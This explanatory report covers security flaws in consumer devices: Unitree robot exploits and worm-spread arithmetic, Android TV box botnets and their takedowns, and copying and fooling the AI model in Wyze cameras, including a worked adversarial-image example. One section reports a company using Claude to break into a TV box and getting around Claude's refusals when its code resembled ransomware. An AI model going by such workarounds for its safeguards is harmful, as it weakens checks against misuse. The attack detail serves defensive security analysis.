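Related problems kept appearing in 2026. In February, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware files, so they could alter a file and a robot might still trust it. The record covers all the models Unitree then sold, though it reports that nobody had published a way to subvert the update process itself. In May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described how Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, ran commands on a robot dog through the Wi-Fi password. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another command injection in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, in firmware newer than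 the versions AHA! had tested for UniPwn. A company that fixes such flaws one at a time may have many left, because its programmers may have pasted outside text into commands anywhere in the code.

### UniBLEed: a key for each robot, released to anyone

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published the results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. They describe two flaws in the G1 EDU, the version sold for research and teaching, when running firmware up to 1.5.2. Each flaw has its own number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

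CVE-2026-76640 begins with the robot sending its key over Bluetooth to any nearby device, encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud service could open it. That design is reasonable, but according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the service opened the key for anyone with a valid Unitree account and never checked whether the account owned the robot. The Romo lacked the same kind of authorisation check.

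With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join his own hotspot. He then exploited a buffer overflow, a type of flaw programmers have known about for decades, by sending the Bluetooth program more text than it had reserved memory for. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including an entry that determined what the program ran next, and this gave him root access.

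An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-76639 over a local network through the G1's AI chatbot. The chatbot accepts files as "knowledge" to draw on in conversation, but it barely checked their names. An attacker could therefore choose a name that placed the file in a folder whose contents another program would run as root. Laflamme also used this flaw to find the Bluetooth program's location in memory, because the overflow would have been unreliable without that information.

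*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacker could watch and listen through the robot, replace its onboard AI models, or disable its collision detection. Laflamme said the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), enough to hurt a child it walked into.

The sources disagree about which robots are affected. The title of Laflamme's write-up, quoted in full in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range. The official records list only the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model, and The Hacker News found no confirmation that other robots are affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) says the attack needs no credentials. The robot itself requires none, but Laflamme's method needed a free Unitree account.

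Unitree handled this report far better than the one in 2025. It added the ownership check to its cloud service between 1 July and 6 August, before Laflamme published. It also paid him a reward of $5,000 according to Paganini, or $6,700 according to Modern Robotics. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

Unitree could act quickly because UniBLEed depended on the company's servers. A worm using UniBLEed would have had to request a key from Unitree for each new robot, so one change to the cloud service interrupted the attack on every G1 EDU at once. UniPwn never contacted the servers, so only new firmware on each robot could stop it.

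The cloud repair did not remove the overflow from the robots. Someone who had already collected a robot's key, or whose account was linked to the robot, could still get in. Modern Robotics reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September 2026, blocks the whole attack chain, but Laflamme has not checked this.

### How many robots a chain would need

Laflamme tested the spread on two G1s in one room. UniPwn's published demonstration only restarted a robot. Neither test shows how far a worm would spread, but a simple model gives a rough idea.

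Suppose that robots are scattered at random, with ρ of them per square kilometre, and that Bluetooth reaches r kilometres. Let p be the share that are switched on and vulnerable. An infected robot then has on average

m = pρπr²

victims within range. For points scattered at random on a plane, long chains form only if m is above about 4.5. Below that, the infection runs out of neighbours after a small cluster.

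If every robot is vulnerable and the range is 30 metres, a long chain needs about 1,600 robots per square kilometre. If walls cut the range to 10 metres, it needs about 14,000. At 70 metres, the maximum range of the HOBOT window cleaner's Bluetooth module, it needs about 290, or roughly one robot for every 20 people in a city as dense as London. If only half the robots are vulnerable, the required densities double.

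Humanoids are nowhere near that common. Mayoral-Vilches wrote in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) that even the most successful companies had deployed only small numbers, in carefully controlled trials. More have been sold since, but an infection spreading from flat to flat across a city is still implausible.

In the model, robots stay where they are, but these can walk. People also lend them, resell them and take them to trade fairs, and a single infected robot could start a new cluster wherever it goes. The threshold also doesn't matter inside one building. A dozen G1s in a laboratory may all be within range of each other, so a worm that reached one could reach all of them. Paganini names warehouses, laboratories and campuses as the places to worry about, and the arithmetic supports that.

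TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* judged a robot-to-robot infection unlikely, because an attack that works in a laboratory may fail when robots are configured differently, run different firmware, are on separate networks or are far apart. Distance is the strongest of these arguments. Separate networks don't stop an attack over Bluetooth, and Unitree's firmware varies less than its range of robots suggests. TechRadar added that makers and operators would be unwise to dismiss the threat as theoretical.

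No one has publicly reported either flaw spreading outside a test. In August 2026, CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marked UniBLEed's Bluetooth flaw as absent from KEV, the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. For one of the UniPwn flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025) shows an exploit-prediction score of about 1% on 29 October 2026, which means an estimated chance of about 1% that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days.

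This is reassuring, but less so than it would be for a router, because attacks on routers cross the internet, where monitoring groups can count them. Nobody monitors warehouses for robots attacking each other over Bluetooth, and staff might mistake an infected robot's odd behaviour for a malfunction.

### What a G1 sends to outside servers

The September 2025 paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, also examined what the G1 does when nobody has attacked it. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two outside servers, and it reconnected automatically whenever the link dropped. The operator received no notice. To read the traffic, the researchers recorded ten minutes of it inside the robot, at the point where its software hands data over for encryption.

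Every 300 seconds the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes of data on its battery condition, its orientation, the torque and temperature of each joint, which services were running, and the load on its computer. The robot's software could also stream sound and video, but the researchers say that their limited inspection could not confirm that it sent either to the servers. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report is less careful, and its summary lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits.

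The researchers measured about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, but a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes averages only about 0.0001 megabits per second. The paper does not explain the difference. The measured rate may be a brief peak, or the robot may have been sending something else that the capture missed.

The researchers argue that sending this data without consent breaches European privacy law, and they worry about Chinese authorities' access to it. A maker needs some data of this kind to support its robots, such as battery and joint readings that would help it find faults, but it could still tell owners and let them refuse.

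A more immediate danger to privacy may be on the owner's local network. Programs inside the G1 exchange camera images, sound and laser scans without encryption, and the researchers found that anyone on the same network could intercept them.

They also installed CAI, Alias Robotics' hacking tool, on the G1 to see what an attacker could do from there. It mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers and prepared logins with the robot's own credentials. The researchers chose not to use these logins, so they showed preparation for an attack on the back end but not a successful one. The experiment still illustrates how an infection of one robot might reach the maker's servers, because a captured robot holds credentials that those servers accept. Another team, which gave a talk hosted by the German hacker association CCC, had found a more direct route, a flaw in Unitree's cloud that let them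 take over any G1 connected to the internet.

Despite all this, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. In comparing it with the industry, they say it has no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own finding that all units share keys. If they are right about the rest of the industry, other robots are probably less secure.

### A public list of robot flaws

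The database of robot flaws launched on 2 December 2026 gives some idea of how typical Unitree is. According to Modern Robotics, the database's organisers assessed 1,134 records covering robots, drones and related AI software. An attacker could exploit 897 of them (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65%) could be exploited over a network with no login and no action by the user. The organisers judged that 81 could seriously affect people's physical safety, but this figure is not a count of injuries or attacks.

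These proportions cover only the flaws that people have found and published. Researchers may look harder for remote flaws, which make a stronger demonstration than flaws that need physical access. The organisers also have a commercial interest. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, attributes the group's Robotic Hacking Village to researchers at a VicOne laboratory, and VicOne (2026) describes itself as a leader in security for robots and similar machines.

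It is also not the first such list. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier one that anyone could contribute to, and Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020. The new total of 1,134, which also covers drones and AI software, is therefore a better measure of what its organisers have collected so far than of how many flaws exist.

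## Android TV boxes: malware installed before the sale

An Android TV box is a small computer that plugs into a television and streams video. Most are cheap, ordinary devices rather than AI products, but they are the best-documented case of malware entering homes inside millions of new devices, and AI products use the same factories, chips and app stores. Many TV boxes arrive with malware already installed. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2 November 2026) accuses one manufacturer of putting it there on purpose to make money, whereas DJI and Unitree left flaws in their products by mistake.

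### From the factory to the first start

Several companies may work on a cheap box before anyone buys it. One designs the circuit board, another adapts Android to it, and a brand adds its own apps. Any of them can put malware in the firmware, which the factory then copies onto every unit.

HUMAN Security, a company that fights advertising fraud, exposed a scheme of this kind in 2023 and named it BADBOX. TechRadar's *Cheap Android TV boxes shipped with "unkillable" malware* lists seven TV boxes and a tablet that were sold infected, and reports a total of at least 74,000 infected devices. The malware in the firmware was only a loader. When the owner first switched the box on, the loader contacted a command server, the machine from which a botnet's operators send orders, and downloaded more malware from it. The operators could therefore change what the boxes did long after the sale.

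Its successor, BADBOX 2.0, reached devices in three ways, according to HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2025). Some devices had the backdoor in their firmware, and others fetched it from a command server when first switched on. Owners also installed it themselves by downloading altered copies of popular apps from unofficial app stores, where the researchers found more than 200 such copies. The altered apps, such as one for screen casting, still worked, so owners had no reason to suspect them. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warns that some devices require owners to download such apps during set-up.

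Loading the malware after the first start also gets it past inspectors. Google tests Android devices before certifying them, and in 2025 Google and the FBI advised buyers to look for that certification, which the BADBOX 2.0 devices lacked. But Videostrong, the Chinese manufacturer Google accused in November, had got around the tests. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that Videostrong's boxes loaded the malicious code just after the owner first switched them on. Google says it has since closed the gap.

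The malware, XCPE, controlled the whole system. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that it kept a connection open over MQTT, the protocol DJI used for its vacuums, and that the operators could use this connection to install apps, capture the screen and enter keystrokes. If Google is right, Videostrong had most of the powers of central control and used them against its own customers, and signed updates cannot protect customers from the maker itself.

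### Kimwolf: infection from inside the home

The Kimwolf botnet got into boxes through residential proxy software that was already running in people's homes. A residential proxy service rents out home internet connections. It routes a customer's request through a box in someone's home, so the request reaches the website from the household's IP address instead of the customer's. Some people knowingly install proxy software for a small payment, but The Hacker News (2026) quotes Google as saying that it also comes pre-loaded on devices or hidden in apps.

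According to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, Kimwolf's operators had been infecting other connected devices under the name Aisuru since August 2024 and moved on to Android TV boxes around August 2025. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy networks, explains how the botnet then grew so fast.

The operators used proxy services as a customer would, but they asked a box to connect to itself or to another device in the same home, rather than to a website. The proxy services should have refused such requests, but many did not. A home router blocks connections that start outside the home, but it would not normally block these because they came from a box inside.

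Attackers could often get into these devices through Android Debug Bridge, a tool developers use to install and run software on a device they are testing. Boxes should be sold with it switched off. Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in the pool of IPIDEA, one of the largest proxy services, accepted debug connections without authentication. Kimwolf would infect a box within minutes of its joining the pool. Synthient also bought several of the most common models and confirmed that they came with proxy software already installed.

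XLab published the first public analysis of Kimwolf, *Kimwolf Exposed*, based on a sample it received on 24 October 2025, and estimated that the botnet had 1.8 million devices. So many boxes looked up Kimwolf's command domain that it overtook Google at the top of Cloudflare's ranking of the most popular domains. Synthient estimates more than 2 million devices, though it saw about 12 million internet addresses a week. Internet providers keep giving homes new addresses, so counting addresses means counting many boxes several times.

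On 17 December, Synthient warned 11 proxy providers. On 28 December, IPIDEA, which according to Synthient had no connection to Kimwolf's operators, stopped its customers from reaching devices inside homes. Krebs reports that dozens of providers made repairs and that Kimwolf broke up into much smaller pieces. The boxes were still as insecure as before, but the proxy providers, which had never made a TV box, protected them by changing their own networks, much as Unitree protected the G1 EDU by changing its cloud service.

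### Who pays and who profits

The MoYu Group, one of four groups that HUMAN Security connects to BADBOX 2.0, charged $13.64 for 5 gigabytes of traffic through infected devices, or about $2.73 a gigabyte. At that price, a million boxes each relaying one gigabyte a month would bring in $2.7 million a month. Kimwolf's sellers were far cheaper, offering unlimited traffic for $1,400 a month, which would have bought about 500 gigabytes from MoYu. They could afford this because households were paying for the hardware, electricity and internet connection.

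Customers of proxy services pay for home internet addresses because websites trust them more than addresses in data centres. Proxies have lawful uses, but Krebs lists account break-ins, advertising fraud and the mass copying of web pages for AI projects among their common uses. Researchers at HUMAN Security watched an infected device in their laboratory try to take over somebody's account. In one week of June 2026, Google (2026) saw 316 separate clusters of attackers, including spies and criminals, using connections it suspected came from one proxy service, NetNut.

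Criminals who control infected devices can use them for advertising fraud without finding an outside customer. BADBOX 2.0 devices opened a hidden browser window, loaded a game site full of ads, and scrolled and clicked according to a script. Advertisers paid for this activity as if a person had seen the ads. Another version of the scheme, which hid ads inside apps, produced 5 billion fraudulent ad requests a week at its peak.

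Kimwolf's operators also sold attacks that flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Synthient cites a peak of 29.7 terabits per second. Spread over two million boxes, that is about 15 megabits per second each, which many home connections can send without the household noticing much. Some victims received extortion demands, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators also put another company's proxy software on already infected boxes, and they seem to have earned money from those installations.

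The profits reach established businesses too. Krebs reports that the FBI holds NetNut, owned by the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum Technologies, responsible for a botnet of TV boxes called Popa. Google's account of XCPE lists Honeygain among the proxy software that infected boxes routinely downloaded. Honeygain's owner, Oxylabs of Lithuania, reportedly reached a valuation of $3.6 billion in October 2026 and did not respond to Krebs. Finding a company's software on an infected box does not prove that the company knew how it got there, because proxy firms pay others to distribute their software and may not check how it is done.

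Boxes with preinstalled malware are usually cheap, but not always. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) reports that the Superbox, which came with intrusive proxy software, cost about $400 and was on sale through Walmart and Best Buy. The digital-rights group EFF points out that owners may also get into trouble with the authorities, since a crime committed through a box appears to come from the owner's home.

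### Taking over the command servers

A botnet of a million boxes needs a server to send it commands, and defenders attack the botnet by targeting the boxes' connection to that server. The malware usually finds the server through a domain name, so the operators can move to a new server by pointing the name at it. Defenders who take over the name can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, which sends no commands but can count the boxes that connect to it.

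Google sued 25 unnamed defendants over the BADBOX 2.0 botnet in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 27 June 2025 directed domain registries to put the botnet's domains under Google's control, within three business days if possible. It also let Google ask hosting companies to block the botnet's traffic, shut down its servers, preserve the evidence, and keep the action confidential until they had finished, so that the operators would have no time to move. Google could return to court to add new domains.

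According to the order, the botnet includes more than ten million devices. HUMAN Security had estimated more than one million in January 2025, and the FBI wrote of "millions" in June. The botnet may have grown, or Google may have counted devices that HUMAN Security could not see. The court's figure comes from Google, and because the defendants were unnamed, probably no one challenged it.

After the servers are taken, the loader remains in the boxes' firmware and keeps requesting commands. A factory reset restores the original software, including the malware. If the owner deleted XCPE, it reinstalled itself at the next restart from a part of the storage that holds the manufacturer's software. Normally the maker would send an update, but here the maker was the suspect, so f, the share of copies never repaired, is 1. Synthient advises owners to destroy boxes infected with Kimwolf.

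Operators who keep or regain some way of reaching the boxes can therefore start again. After the first BADBOX servers went down in 2023, HUMAN Security found new servers in spring 2024 with test versions of another backdoor. Germany redirected many of the remaining BADBOX domains that December. By January 2025, BADBOX 2.0 had infected more than a million devices. HUMAN Security concedes that these disruptions do not affect the supply chain, which can keep producing infected boxes.

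Defenders have since gone after the proxy services as well, because they are what makes the boxes worth infecting.

| Date | Target | Action | Effect that the participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | IPIDEA | Google and partners dismantled much of its infrastructure | Millions fewer devices in its pool |
| March 2026 | Kimwolf and three other botnets | The US seized domains and servers; Canada and Germany also acted against the operators | Disrupted control of botnets that had infected over 3 million devices |
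| July 2026 | NetNut | Google disabled its accounts; the FBI seized hundreds of domains | Millions fewer devices in its pool |
| Late October 2026 (announced 2 November) | XCPE | Google and partners took down its domains and servers | 1.3 million boxes cut off, and an expected 10 million other devices |

The aftermath of the IPIDEA operation was disappointing. Google found that proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it, so a service can appear to work normally soon after a takedown. Arrests may have a more lasting effect. In May 2026, police in Ottawa arrested a 23-year-old man whom US prosecutors charge with developing and operating Kimwolf, according to Alaska Native News (2026).

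The XCPE operation is the latest and, in Brundage's opinion, probably the largest against TV boxes with backdoors. According to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026), Japan's National Police Agency took part, and the infected boxes were in more than 200 countries. The figure of 10 million other devices is a forecast Google made on the day of the announcement, not a later measurement. Videostrong's criminal customers also spread their malware by other means, and Google expected them to lose those devices too because it had taken down their command domains. The figure counts devices that criminals would no longer be able to command, but those devices may still be infected.

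Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices. The ban does more to keep new infected boxes out of shops than seizing a domain does, though the company could presumably still build uncertified ones.

### Taking a box apart with Claude

Someone has to find a command server before anyone can seize it, and there are far more models of box than people who can examine them. The traditional way to examine a box is to open it, unsolder its memory chips and read the firmware from them. In April 2026, Spur (2026), a company that sells data about proxy networks, described how it had given the job to Anthropic's Claude. A Spur researcher had joined an Anthropic programme that lets vetted security professionals use Claude for work it would normally refuse.

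Spur put a suspicious streaming box in an isolated laboratory and asked Claude to break into it, copy its data and report anything odd. Claude wrote a program that imitated a remote control, but it could not see the television screen, so it asked an engineer to describe what was on it. Spur then added equipment that let Claude see the picture, turn the power on and off, and connect USB cables.

The box's developers had blocked Claude's first attempts. An engineer then reset the box, which made it download its system software again. Claude noticed that the developers had mistakenly signed many of the system apps with a standard Android development key, which many people have. Claude used the key to sign its own app, gained system-level access within a few hours, and found a hidden service that could install more apps without the owner's consent.

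The box's purpose is less certain. Spur's working theory is that someone activates individual boxes to capture sports broadcasts available only in certain regions, rather than renting them out as general proxies.

Claude also refused several times when the code it was writing began to look like ransomware or a tool for stealing data. Spur got around the refusals using means it says a typical criminal would not have. The refusals inconvenienced Spur, a defender, but the same code would have been useful to an attacker.

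Spur has a product to sell, and its account ends with an invitation to a free trial. The account covers one unnamed box and does not compare Claude's time with a human analyst's. An engineer supervised every step, thought of the reset and loaded the app from a USB stick. The account is decent evidence that Claude can do much of an expert's work on such a box under supervision, but not that it can examine boxes without human help, which Spur calls its next milestone.

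### What an AI toy would inherit

Malware like this can infect other products too. Researchers found XCPE in karaoke machines, digital signs and remote healthcare devices, and BADBOX 2.0 in projectors, tablets and car entertainment systems. A company that wants to sell a talking toy could buy a ready-made Android board from a similar supplier and add a microphone, a loudspeaker and a connection to a hosted model. It might never inspect the board's firmware. People who download models run a related risk, since a model file can also carry malicious code.

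The buyer may not be able to find out who made the device. Simons (2026), in *A major Android TV box maker just got busted by Google*, identifies Videostrong as the company behind MECOOL, a brand sold on Amazon and AliExpress. Krebs, citing Synthient, says that another Chinese company, Skyworth, sells MECOOL boxes and that they contained Videostrong's malware. If journalists who cover the subject can't agree on who is behind a brand, a parent choosing a toy or anyone seeking a security update has little chance of finding out. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses this problem partly by placing duties on importers as well as makers.

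An infected toy could do some things that a TV box can't, because it would have a microphone in a room where people talk and a voice that a child may trust. The Eiliko case showed what an outsider can do with such a voice through the maker's servers, and malware in the firmware might do the same without using those servers. Criminals would probably still use the toy as a proxy first. Proxies bring in steady money and work best when nobody notices them, whereas owners soon put away a toy that starts saying strange things. Listening in or manipulating someone would make more sense against a few chosen victims than across all the infected toys. Criminals might also want the computing power, and researchers have already run an AI model on TV boxes in a laboratory.

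If the toy runs its own model, the model may be worth stealing too. Malware with system-level access could probably copy it, but a thief could more easily buy one toy and take it apart.

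## Wyze cameras: copying and altering the AI model inside a device

Wyze makes cheap home cameras, some of which run a small AI model on the device that recognises people, so that the owner can get an alert when somebody comes to the door. In August 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer reported in *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) that they had gained full control of the cameras, obtained the model and sometimes made it overlook a person. They presented the work at DEF CON the same year.

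HiddenLayer sells AI security. Its website, which hosts its *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024) on one of the flaws, advertises a scanner for AI models and a service that detects attacks on them. The company therefore benefits when people worry about their models, but its researchers were open about what failed.

### Two ways to the model

The team first used an existing hacking tool to gain root access to an older camera, the V3, running outdated firmware. They found the AI model inside a larger program file that the camera had downloaded from Wyze's servers, so they recorded the camera's requests and imitated them. The requests relied on public details, such as the product model and firmware version, and the servers sent back the AI files for both the V3 and the newer V3 Pro. A competitor could probably have copied the model without opening a camera.

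To experiment on the V3 Pro, the researchers needed control of the camera. They got it through command injection, exploiting the same kind of mistake Unitree made with Wi-Fi passwords. During set-up, the V3 Pro reads the name of the owner's Wi-Fi network from a QR code, so the researchers put a command in the name. Wyze fixed the flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it, but they still had a camera they had not updated.

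Wyze released the V4 in March 2024. It had not published the V4's firmware, so the team unsoldered the memory chip and read the firmware from it. The V4 had the flaw that Wyze had fixed in the V3 Pro, this time reachable over Bluetooth. Wyze fixed it after HiddenLayer reported it. MITRE's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024) lists the affected camera as the V4 Pro and gives two different cutoffs for the vulnerable versions, so an owner could not easily tell from that record whether a camera was safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6247* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the V3.

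Tracey and colleagues report no change to the way Wyze's servers hand out the model.

### Hiding a person from the camera

The V3 Pro's model needs a special chip, so the researchers could not run it on an ordinary computer. They intercepted the messages between the camera's main program and its AI program and fed in their own pictures. For each picture, the model returned labels, such as person, vehicle or pet, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The camera alerted the owner to a person only if the confidence for that label was above 0.5.

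The team hid people most reliably by editing two settings files on the camera, without changing the model's weights. They suppressed detections by changing the confidence limits, and they made the camera report a person as a package by swapping labels.

The researchers also tried to fool the camera from outside. They overlaid pictures of other objects on photographs of people, kept the ones that lowered the model's confidence most, and printed them. When someone held up a picture of a car, the camera reported a vehicle with a confidence of 0.87 and no person. When the researchers digitally blanked out the car in the same image, the model detected a person with a confidence of 0.82. A picture of a dog lowered the model's confidence for a person from 0.81 to 0.45, just enough to prevent an alert.

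But slight changes in distance or angle altered the result, and the researchers judged the pictures too unreliable for a real attack. They had found the pictures by trial and error. They did not report an attack calculated from the model's weights, leaving that for a second part.

### Copying, editing and fooling

Copying a model mainly hurts the maker, which loses something it paid to develop. It also endangers camera owners, because a copy helps an attacker prepare other attacks.

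Most measurements of how easily people can copy models come from phone apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and models could still be extracted from 66% of those that did. If both figures count apps, about 80% of the apps were open to copying. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, reviews a larger study from 2024 in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another tool extracted models and got them working again for 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

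*THEMIS* (2025) goes further than the 41%, stating that most models in apps are unprotected because developers know little about model theft and lack ready-made tools against it. None of these counts covers cameras, toys or robots. Wyze is only one company, but its model also had little protection.

Editing a model can hurt the owner directly. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues also review, adds a small branch to a finished model to detect a trigger, such as a particular object. The model gives the answer the attacker chose when the trigger appears and works normally the rest of the time. The attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a newer tool that could rewrite the weights in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. The tool adds a hidden mark to prove who owns a model, but an attacker could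 change weights in a similar way.

An attacker who edits a model must then get the altered version onto other people's devices, for example by persuading them to install a doctored app. With a Wyze camera, the attacker would have had to break into the camera itself or into the servers that all Wyze cameras download the model from. An attacker can fool a model without touching the victim's device, just by putting something in front of the camera.

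### Calculating a misleading picture

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes to a picture will mislead it. The standard formula is

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. ∇L(x), the gradient of the loss with respect to x, measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function turns each of these rates into +1 if brightening the pixel increases the loss, −1 if it reduces it, and 0 if it does neither. The small number ε sets how far each pixel may change.

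Suppose a camera has four pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its model computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

and converts it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that a person is there. For the picture x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5), the score is 0.4 and the confidence is 0.60, so the owner gets an alert.

The correct answer is "person", so the loss rises whenever the score falls. Darkening the first and third pixels lowers the score, and so does brightening the second and fourth. The signs are therefore (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the altered picture is (0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6). Its score is −0.2 and the confidence drops to 0.45, so there is no alert.

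No pixel changed by more than a tenth of the range, but every change pushed the score in the same direction. A larger picture has more small changes that can add up. The V3's model takes in 448 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 344,064 numbers, so a much smaller ε may be enough, and a person might not notice the difference.

Computing the gradient requires the weights. Models in apps often come in a form that can produce outputs but can't compute gradients. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 such models back into a form that could compute them. Attacks using the recovered gradients succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary attacks without them.

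### From one camera to another

Two identical copies of a model do the same arithmetic, so a picture file that fools one also fools the other. An attacker can try thousands of pictures on a camera at home and use the best one against other cameras.

Even copies that differ can share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues proposed giving every user a disguised variant of the model. They found that an attacker with the undisguised original could fool the variants 80% of the time, while an attacker with only one variant could fool the others 46% of the time. So to benefit from the disguise, a maker would have to keep the original off every device and public download server.

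These tests fed identical image files to the models. In a real attack, the victim's camera takes its own photograph, which differs from the attacker's. If the camera is further away, the printed pattern covers fewer pixels and its fine details blur. From the side, the pattern looks narrower and some of it may be hidden. Dim light reduces the pattern's contrast, and shadows or glare may cover part of it.

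Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured two of these effects. They attached printed patterns to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. Each pattern was meant to make a model report a specific wrong object. The patterns worked in 45% of the photographs overall, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

| Distance | Up to 15° from straight on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
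|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 metres | 25% | 20% | No figure |

The 67% figure goes against the trend, which may be due to the objects the team happened to photograph from that position. For close views at steep angles, the usual method of pasting the pattern into an image on a computer predicted a rate of 60%, but the true rate was 0.2%. Such simulations can therefore badly overstate the danger. Yuan and Zhang say lighting also has an effect, but they did not measure it.

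An attacker can prepare for some of this variation by simulating many rotations, sizes and perspectives and looking for a pattern that raises the average loss across them, rather than the loss for one picture. In Yuan and Zhang's simulated scenes, patterns made without this step had almost no effect once the camera moved.

Hiding a person may be easier than producing one chosen wrong answer, but distance also matters. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patterns in front of a camera, and the patterns worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a detector's accuracy against a printed pattern rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Two existing defences that detect and remove such patterns also worked on the printed version.

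A burglar usually comes into a camera's view from several metres away and keeps moving. To prevent an alert, the pattern would have to work in nearly every frame the camera checks, so a 45% success rate would not help much. An attacker could reuse a good pattern on every camera with the same model, but its success would still depend on the conditions at each doorway.

### What a data centre can hide

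The owner of a camera can disconnect it from the internet and query its model for months without the maker knowing, whereas the provider of a hosted model can cut off an account that sends suspiciously many requests.

The camera must also contain everything it needs to run the model, including the key if the model is encrypted. The owner can open the case and look for that key, whereas in a data centre, guards and locked rooms keep people away from the hardware. A maker of cheap cameras has to build the protection into each unit, with little spare memory, computing power or money.

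### Four defences against someone holding the device

| Defence | What it can stop | What an attacker holding the device can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model file | Copying from storage or from a download | Read the decrypted model from memory |
| Protected processor area | Copying by malware or by an altered operating system | Attack the chip physically, or study whatever runs outside the area |
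| Integrity check | Running an edited model | Copy the model, or remove a check that runs in ordinary software |
| Hardware that never releases the weights | Direct copying of the weights | Question the model and train an imitation |

None of them prevents a misleading picture from working, because the device is running the correct model on the picture it received.

Encryption would have made Wyze's model downloads useless to anyone without the key. But a device generally has to decrypt the model to run it, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that attackers can then copy the decrypted weights from memory. Attackers may also be able to get the key. Wyze encrypted its cameras' log files, but Tracey and colleagues found the same key in the firmware of every camera they examined.

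Many processors have a protected area that the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read. Even malware with root access can't copy a model that runs there. However, the area usually has little memory and no direct access to the fast AI chip, which is a problem for language models with billions of weights.

*TZ-LLM* addresses this by enlarging the protected memory when needed and letting the protected area use the AI chip. According to Huang and colleagues, the first word of an answer then takes 5% to 28% longer, and later words are 1% to 5% slower. That slowdown is modest on a phone, but a cheap toy may lack the necessary hardware. This approach also requires trusting the AI chip and its drivers, and NCC Group warns in *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study Google commissioned, that flaws in such components can leak data.

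To reduce computation inside the protected area, another design does the heavy arithmetic outside it on disguised weights and corrects the results inside. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several published disguises fail because companies often build a private model by adjusting a public one, so the private weights still resemble the public ones. The disguises shuffle columns of weights, multiply them by secret numbers, or add a limited amount of noise. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by 2 gives (2, 4, 6), which has the same proportions, so an attacker can match it with a similar column in the public model.

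The researchers combined several disguised versions from one device and trained briefly on a little data, which produced models that performed nearly as well as the originals. They also propose a stronger disguise, which defeated their attack. But they did not test it against an attack designed to defeat it, and they do not claim it would withstand one.

The protected area can fail too. Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that broke into such areas by manipulating the processor's power controls to cause errors.

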